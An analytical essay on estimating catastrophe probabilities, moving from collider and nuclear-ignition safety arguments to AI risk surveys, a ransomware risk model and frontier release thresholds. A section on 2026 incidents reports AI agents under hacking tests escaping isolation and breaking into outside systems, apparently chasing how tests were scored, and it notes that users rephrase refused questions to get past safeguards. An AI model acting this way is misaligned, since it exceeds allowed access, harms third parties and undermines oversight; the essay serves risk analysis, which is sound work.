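Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing collisions similar to RHIC's for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this to examine another possible disaster, in which a collision shifts empty space into a state of lower energy and destroys everything. They counted about 10^47 comparable collisions close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues divided the second number by the first in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and put the chance of such a disaster below 2 in 10^36.

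One argument that colliders will not produce a dangerous strangelet relies on the survival of the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have struck iron in the surface about 10^28 times. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably break up before it stopped, but two beams that collide head-on could leave one almost at rest.

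Dar's team therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would gather in the gas that forms stars, and those stars would later explode. Astronomers see fewer than about five exploding stars per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and the team assumed that strangelets could not have increased the rate by more than half. This gave an upper bound of 1 in 10^19 for the chance that a RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the bound was 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

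Jaffe and colleagues noted that this bound fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but live long enough to do harm on Earth. They thought the assumptions needed for the bounds to fail were far-fetched, and relied mainly on theoretical reasons why RHIC could not make a dangerous strangelet.

### When is a bound reassuring?

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003) replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this was a mistake. If the probability of disaster is 2 in a billion a year, the expected number of disasters in 500 million years is one, which means a 63% chance of at least one.

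Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population, about six billion. A bound of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound in the revised Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would authorise an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, so neither bound was enough on its own. The review's first version had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed this phrase and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what limit was acceptable.

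De Rújula, who led a similar panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had offered the result, 120 expected deaths, as a forecast. Kent stressed, however, that the true risk might well be zero, since a bound is only the highest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out. Anyone who offers a bound as proof of safety has to show that a risk that high would be acceptable.

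The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Kent later pointed out that the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the risk had been exactly at the stated bound. The rule of three gives a bound about three times as high for the usual 95% confidence.

Kent proposed a much stricter limit based on British policy for radioactive waste, which allowed about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing around five people. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the same expected loss gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. If future generations count as well, his limit falls to 1 in 10^22. The reasoning of Ord and colleagues implies that hardly any argument is reliable enough to show that an experiment meets such a limit. Dividing a tolerable expected loss by the severity can therefore give a limit too low for any evidence to show that it has been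 met.

Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival, like the years without nuclear war, is a record that only survivors can observe. They corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts overlook flaws in important safety arguments, but it also shows that correcting a flaw may leave the conclusion unchanged.

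### The Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 CERN was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the main public fear was that it would create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. CERN's management asked five physicists to review the danger. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. They also had to account for speed, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move faster than one made by the LHC and might pass straight through the planet.

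The safety case for the LHC uses several arguments, each of which still works if the previous one fails. In Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes, but it might if space has extra dimensions. Any black hole it made should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody has observed. If black holes did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays and accumulated billions of them without harm.

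That leaves black holes that are both stable and uncharged. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, they would take billions of years to do any harm. If it has five or six, they would grow faster, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have trapped the ones made by cosmic rays. These black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

Several arguments together make a better safety case than a single bound. The known process by which a black hole loses its charge relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, black holes might not evaporate, but they would probably stay charged, which makes the next argument stronger. Ord and colleagues praised this approach, though they didn't think it settled the matter.

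The review gave no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the review, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. The chance of a flaw in the argument is so much larger that this number is almost useless as an estimate of the actual risk.

Ord and colleagues instead worked backwards from a tolerable loss. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the probability that it kills all 6.5 billion people on Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they knew of no good argument for a figure that low. There is good reason to expect a low figure, because a disaster would still require the LHC to make black holes, which is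 possible only in some speculative theories. But this doesn't establish that the figure is below 0.15%.

The LHC has since run for years without such a disaster. That rules out a high annual probability but can't distinguish one in a million from 1 in 10^40.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the bomb, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail, Bethe recalled in an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets, just before the first nuclear test in July 1945, on whether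 it would destroy the world.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. They compared the energy fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. Where data were missing, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide at high energy.

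Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to use up more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Collisions between electrons and light would drain still more energy from such a large volume of hot air.

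The report summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* calls a chain reaction in air "impossible". But Kent notes that the body of the report leaves a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommends further work. The report gives no numerical probability of disaster.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put the chance slightly below that.

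It is unlikely that any such calculation existed. Kent could not see how the physics could have produced the figure, but he thinks Compton probably did give it, because Compton never corrected the article. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Horgan's retelling gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower. If Compton did consider three in a million acceptable, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world population in 1945.

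Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", but later, in the 1970s, he called it "simply impossible". In the formula, "impossible" sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the chance that the argument is wrong. That chance is very small here because the conclusion depends on a simple comparison of energies with a very large margin.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents this investigation as a model for judging claims about catastrophic AI. The physicists could reduce the question to comparing two quantities of energy, an advantage few other analysts have.

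### How much can testing show?

There is also a limit to how small a failure probability engineers can establish by testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), showed that no practical test can establish that software meets the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, establishing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers running continuously about 34 years. Testing a single computer for one year without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,000 per hour.

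Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an analyst has no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees the program run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. An analyst who believes in a failure rate of one in a billion per hour after a short test must therefore have had other strong evidence for it beforehand.

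A test also provides little evidence about conditions it did not include, for AI models as well as aircraft. A fleet of airliners flying 100 million hours a year would provide the missing evidence after 30 years without a failure, but it would be carrying passengers throughout that time.

### Which remedies work?

Engineers can reach very low failure rates by combining parts they can test. Suppose an aircraft has two computers, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Testing 100 computers for about four months can establish that rate. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures disable both, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million. Two copies of the same program will often fail together. Butler and Finelli warned that programs written by separate teams may also share mistakes, and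 testing to rule this out would take about as long as testing the whole system.

Supposedly independent safety arguments have the same weakness. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million if the flaws are independent. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, that chance rises to about one in 10,000, so the second argument reduces the chance of error by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Kent noted that the evidence from nature and the theoretical arguments at RHIC were not independent, because physicists needed theory to interpret the evidence. The LHC's arguments support each other better, but a single group of five people wrote the review, and four of them worked in CERN's own theory division.

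Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations and that one team try to show the activity is dangerous. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also asked for a devil's advocate, because he considered even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the Earth is at stake. These measures should reveal most arithmetic errors and many bad assumptions, but they are less likely to reveal a mistake that every expert shares, such as Kelvin's.

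Physical barriers also help by reducing the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. A containment that holds nine times out of ten cuts the risk by a factor of ten, even if engineers have misjudged how a reactor core would melt and nobody has noticed the mistake. However, the cause of the accident may also disable the barrier, as the tsunami disabled several of Fukushima's defences.

No barrier would contain a growing black hole, so collider physicists have to rely on learning from early experiments. Kent suggested cautious tests of the physics before RHIC ran in full. Ellis and colleagues planned to use the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions to check the theory behind their argument about strangelets. Such early tests reduce the risk only if a few collisions are much less dangerous than the full programme.

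Safety margins protect against errors in the quantities that a model includes. In 1954 Los Alamos expected its Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million because the designers had overlooked reactions in the bomb's lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error of that size in the ignition calculation could have eliminated its safety margin, since energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of only 1.6. It would have made little difference to the gap between six kilograms of plutonium and more than a thousand tonnes.

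## How are the two quantities estimated for AI systems?

Engineers can draw a fault tree for a reactor because they designed its parts. Developers train an AI model on data instead, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that they have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. So an analyst can't calculate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe by multiplying the failure rates of its components. Severity is no easier to estimate, because nobody can defend an upper limit on the harm if people lose control of an advanced system. Legislators, companies and researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing a level of harm and asking only how likely an AI system is to exceed it.

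### Severity floors

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53 (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers larger-scale harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI experts based on a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, uses the highest death toll of the four.

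| Source | People harmed | Or financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| MIT survey | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The two columns don't always describe equally bad events. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $650 million, close to the financial floor in the two laws. A million deaths are equivalent to $13 trillion, or 130 times the survey's financial floor. An event can therefore count as catastrophic in the survey by causing financial damage equivalent to far fewer than a million deaths.

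A floor also sets only a minimum severity. An accident that kills 51 people passes the floor in SB 53, and so does one that kills everybody. The probability of passing the floor is one point on the exceedance curve, and beyond that point the curve may fall steeply or hardly at all. Suppose that death tolls above 50 follow a Pareto distribution. With a tail exponent of 1, one such event in 20,000 would kill more than a million people. With an exponent of 0.5, about what Clauset found for wars, one in 140 would. Two AI systems could therefore have the same probability of passing the legal floor but differ more than a hundredfold in their probability of killing more than a million people.

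Fixing a severity floor still makes estimation easier, because people can estimate the probability of a defined event without agreeing on the worst case. Estimates for two or three floors would be better than one, since they would also show how quickly the probability falls as severity rises.

### What did the MIT survey find?

Saeri's team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might result over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

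They did this for two futures. In the first, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. In the first future, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In the second, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

The table converts the five-year figures for four of the risks to annual probabilities, assuming a constant rate.

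| Risk | Five years, no new safeguards | Per year | Five years, practical safeguards | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4.7% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 4.6% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 3.9% | 11% | 2.3% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 1.4% |

These figures are very high. An annual probability of 4.7% is nearly five times Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, but most of the experts were not predicting the same kind of event.

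The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion of losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial, because some of the listed risks already cause more damage than that each year. One expert may have given a probability of 20% because of a possible pandemic and another because of a long series of expensive cyberattacks, and the average doesn't distinguish between them. Losses that build up gradually may also count. A risk such as unemployment may involve no single failure event, so an annual rate has no clear meaning for it.

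The risks also shouldn't be added together, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all the risks were different descriptions of the same few events, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. The researchers did not ask respondents for the combined probability.

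The estimates also depend on who answered. The team recruited people in four ways and could calculate a response rate for two of them, in which 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. Other respondents volunteered. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, and each rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

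The answer format may also have raised the estimates. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories lean towards giving each an equal share, which is 20% when there are five levels of harm. This could help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with safeguards, although most people would not associate some of them with a million deaths.

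The survey gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities. This interval describes how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true probability is likely to be. The experts disagreed most about this top category.

An earlier tournament that included superforecasters produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But it counted only events that killed at least about 800 million people, and it did not count financial losses, so the two sets of figures could both be right. The survey is more useful for comparing risks than for setting an annual probability. For example, its experts expected practical safeguards to cut the catastrophic risk from competition between developers by more than half, but the risk from concentration of power by only about two fifths. Even this comparison is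 rough, because the survey did not specify the safeguards.

### AI and human-caused epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question. It had 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The question includes both accidents and attacks, and its threshold counts only deaths, not financial losses.

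The participants then estimated the probability again, assuming that AI models had reached certain levels of ability. One such level was matching a leading team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. Finally, they assumed that governments and companies had added safeguards. AI companies would keep control of their models and make them harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and firms that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen orders and customers.

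| Assumption | Median specialist's annual probability | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No such AI ability | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the virologists | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI matches the virologists, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The difference between the first two rows is more useful to a decision maker than either figure alone. If specialists tend to exaggerate the risk of epidemics, they probably do so in both rows, and the fivefold increase may still be about right. But the AI model's help may not account for the whole increase. Someone who learns that AI has reached this level may also conclude that biology in general is advancing faster than expected, and raise the estimate for that reason.

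The study also tested how well the specialists could predict AI progress. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test in spring 2025, an OpenAI model already matched them. The specialists' 1.5% estimate, which they had given for the next decade, therefore applied to the present. Their mistake about timing is a reason to doubt forecasts that depend on when AI will reach some ability, but it is weaker evidence about their knowledge of epidemics.

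The historical record is too limited to show whether an annual probability of 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth. Many scientists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 700,000 people. If that was the only human-caused epidemic of this size since 1945, the 90% interval for the annual rate runs from about 0.06% to 6%, which includes both figures.

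### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

In surveys, experts estimate the final probability directly, whereas for a risk model they estimate the quantities used to calculate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of cybercrime and espionage, built for SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. These models follow the steps of an attacker who uses AI, so they can be built without understanding what happens inside the AI system.

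One of the nine is about ransomware, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its computers and demand money. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The team first multiplied four numbers to estimate the yearly loss if the gangs had no useful help from AI.

The first is the number of gangs. The team assumed that 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. It estimated that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of this last group get in through a flaw in internet-connected software. This leaves about ten gangs, with a range of one to 40.

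The second number is how many attacks each gang attempts in a year. The team estimated about 150 from the working time an attack requires, 350 from reports of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay together. It chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The third is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The team estimated a probability for each of nine steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, it gave the attackers a 60% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of running their own programs and a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives 6.4%.

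The fourth is the harm per successful attack. About 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, so the total is about $0.8 million. The expected annual loss is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The first three numbers give a failure rate of 128 successful attacks a year, and the fourth is the mean severity. With so many attacks, multiplying the rate by the mean severity gives a reasonable forecast of a year's losses. The team could also check part of the estimate against actual payments. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these gangs do in the model, their total income would be about $600 million a year, compared with an estimated $813 million paid in 2024.

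### How do benchmark scores change the inputs?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Murray and colleagues used two that test hacking skills: Cybench, which has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to estimate each input if criminals had an AI model that could solve a given task and every easier one. For instance, an expert might estimate that a model able to exploit a particular flaw would raise the criminals' chance of getting into a network from 60% to 70%.

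Small changes to several inputs have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of the four numbers by half, the expected annual loss would be about five times as high.

Nine human experts each gave about 50 estimates per round for the ransomware model. For the other eight models, the team asked an AI model to role-play five cybersecurity specialists. The team also tried this method on the ransomware model. The table shows the results as most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets.

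| Input | AI models of October 2025 | AI that solves all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70 million ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76 million ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Total loss per year | $103 million ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196 million ($30m to $2.9bn) |

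The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution from 100,000 simulations, while the earlier $102 million is a product of best estimates, so the two figures aren't comparable. The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two columns, which are comparable. But the range for the total in the first column covers a factor of about 200, so the model's estimate of the damage is imprecise.

The human experts predicted much larger increases in total loss than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In two of the other models, AI appeared to make attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues think this is partly an error in the method. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed the high values that had raised the mean. They advise against using their figures for decisions.

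The link between a benchmark and the input it is used to estimate is often weak too. No task in either benchmark involves negotiating with a victim, so the team used Cybench's code-breaking puzzles as a rough guide to how much gangs would collect in ransom. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than measures of risk. An AI model with the same score can add little harm if few criminals get access to it, or if companies use AI to improve their defences. The team left both factors out of the ransomware model and assumed that criminals can always get round an AI model's safeguards.

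The method is also better suited to ordinary losses than to catastrophes. Experts estimate the average damage per attack, but Murray and colleagues admit that rare, extreme attacks may account for much of the expected harm. The model doesn't give the probability of a single attack that causes over $1 billion of damage, which is the threshold in SB 53.

### Would experts do better to estimate the total?

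Splitting a question into many parts gives experts more chances to be wrong. If they overestimate the probability of each of the nine steps in the ransomware attack by a tenth, their estimate of the chance of success will be about 2.4 times the true value. They may also know more about the total than about the parts, since companies report successful attacks but criminals don't publish their failures.

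The ransomware model multiplies 200 attempts by a 6.4% chance of success to get about 13 successful attacks a year. Its sources suggest three or four a year per criminal, or about 35 for a gang of ten. Estimating the number directly from those reports would have given a figure almost three times as high, without anyone having to guess how many attempts fail.

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found that splitting a question into parts improved estimates of very large and uncertain quantities but could make other estimates worse.

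Murray and colleagues reply that a detailed model lets experts see exactly where they disagree. When the researchers compared human and simulated experts, the estimates of probabilities differed by only 6% on average. The large differences were in the quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack. Two people could not have discovered this by comparing only their totals. A detailed model is also easier to update when one thing changes, for example when a new AI model solves harder tasks.

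This reply is strongest for AI systems that don't exist yet, because experts have no reports of total losses to rely on. It is weaker when nobody can observe the disputed input. For example, knowing that two experts disagree about the number of criminal gangs does not help much if neither can count them. Where there are records of the total, analysts can estimate it both ways and investigate any gap, as they do when a reactor study and the accident record disagree.

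### Can the 2026 incidents serve as precursors?

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, though they were supposed to be isolated. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed later in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Reuters reported a fourth case at Anthropic in September.

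Whether these incidents are precursors depends on the failure event. Suppose the event is a cyberattack by an uncontrolled AI agent that causes over $1 billion of damage. The agent would have to get out of its test environment, break into an outside system, avoid being stopped, and do damage on that scale. The incidents included the first two steps, so they are evidence about how often those steps happen.

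The five break-ins provide much less evidence about the remaining steps. None led to a catastrophe, but by the calculation used for clean years, this only shows that the chance of a break-in leading to one is below about 45%. In a reactor, a failed pump also has the same effect whatever caused it, whereas what an AI agent does after a break-in may depend on its aim. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored. An agent with that aim might stop once it had the answer, but one with a different aim might continue.

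The number of incidents is also uncertain. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, but they exchanged messages and had a common cause, so it should count once in an estimate of how often such attacks begin, though the number of agents matters for severity. The cases at Anthropic might count as fewer than four if the same mistake in the test setup caused several of them. But some went back to April and became public only at the end of July, so there may be others that nobody has noticed.

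An analyst turns the count into a rate by dividing it by a measure of exposure. Calendar time is the easiest measure to find but probably the worst choice, because companies run far more agents each year. The number of test runs would be better, and the number of hours in which agents had a possible route to the internet would be better still. If there were five break-ins in a million test runs in one year, and companies ran ten million similar tests the following year and changed nothing else, they should expect 50 break-ins, but a rate based on calendar time would predict only five.

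That rate would apply only to similar tests. The agents at OpenAI had been told to attack computer systems, though not Hugging Face's. Customers mostly give agents other work, so the rate per hour of ordinary use could be much lower. Ordinary use could also lead to failures that no test produced.

Results from safety benchmarks need the same adjustment. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied on simple pass or fail rates. Tests contain a far larger share of dangerous requests than normal use does, so a failure rate in a test is not the probability of a failure in use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by the share of real requests that are of the kind tested. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of test questions about poisons, and one real request in 10,000 is about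 poisons, it gives such an answer to one request in 500,000, or 2,000 times a year if it receives a billion requests a year.

The calculation gives the frequency of bad answers, not of harm. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. The calculation also assumes that people ask dangerous questions at a steady rate, but someone who wants to make a poison will rephrase a refused question until the model answers.

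### Why is a constant yearly rate a poor fit?

A failure rate that depends on an AI model's skills may change within months, whereas a reactor stays much the same from one year to the next. According to Murray and colleagues, one of the best AI models of May 2024 solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and one from autumn 2025 solved 55%.

The MIT survey's 21.5% chance over five years is equivalent to 4.7% a year if the rate is constant. If the rate doubled every year, the same five-year figure would mean about 0.8% in the first year and 12% in the fifth. The survey's answers are compatible with both patterns, and a government deciding how soon to act would want to know which is right.

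A rising rate also makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose again that the rate doubles every year. This year then counts as one year at today's rate, last year as half a year, the year before as a quarter, and so on, so even a very long record adds up to no more than two years. By the rule of three, two clean years rule out only rates above about 1.5 events a year.

The rate could fall instead, because companies repair the weaknesses that incidents reveal and better defences may spread faster than the ability to attack. Severity also changes, even without AI. Criminals who used LockBit, once the leading ransomware service, collected about $30,000 per payment in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the service.

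A better approach is to estimate the rate of catastrophe per task or per hour for each AI model and each kind of use, and to revise it when the model, its safeguards or its access to other systems change. The yearly probability then follows from this rate and how much people use the model. This approach requires developers to record how many hours their agents run and under what conditions, as airlines record flight-hours. Because each estimate applies to one model, a developer that replaces its model every few months never accumulates the years of operation that reactor owners have, and has to judge how much of the old model's record applies to the new one.

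## Could a limit on annual probability decide the release of an AI model?

Before a company releases an AI model, either by making it available to users or by publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough. A release threshold is a condition, set in advance, that the model must meet. This could be a limit on the annual probability of a catastrophe, like the limits used for dams, but the leading AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

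### What do companies and the EU require?

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 lists abilities that call for stronger safeguards and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each level. If a model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". It also says it cannot promise to follow its recommendations for the whole industry regardless of what competitors do. Its first policy was firmer, committing the company to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

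OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into High and Critical. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra, and later that month it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

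OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments like the assurance case for Martian samples. It has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to the language of risk analysis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the framework's threshold for cyberattacks, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Calculating expected harm requires a probability and a severity, but the threshold gives no figure for either.

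Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave a number for severity. For example, xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of misuse, but doesn't say what probability of such an event it would accept. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

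The scores measure what companies promise in these documents, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly. They are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that an outsider cannot check whether a released model exceeded its developer's risk limit if the developer never stated one.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), companies that sign must set criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin and report their reasons for releasing a model. They may express a risk as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, or with a word such as "moderate". A company could therefore adopt an annual limit under the Code, but it doesn't have to.

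### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to help set capability thresholds. For example, a regulator might decide that a model may raise the chance of a successful biological attack by no more than a stated amount. Analysts would then estimate how capable a model would have to be to raise the chance by that amount, and developers would test whether their models are that capable. The risk limit would inform the decision to release a model but would not decide it, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

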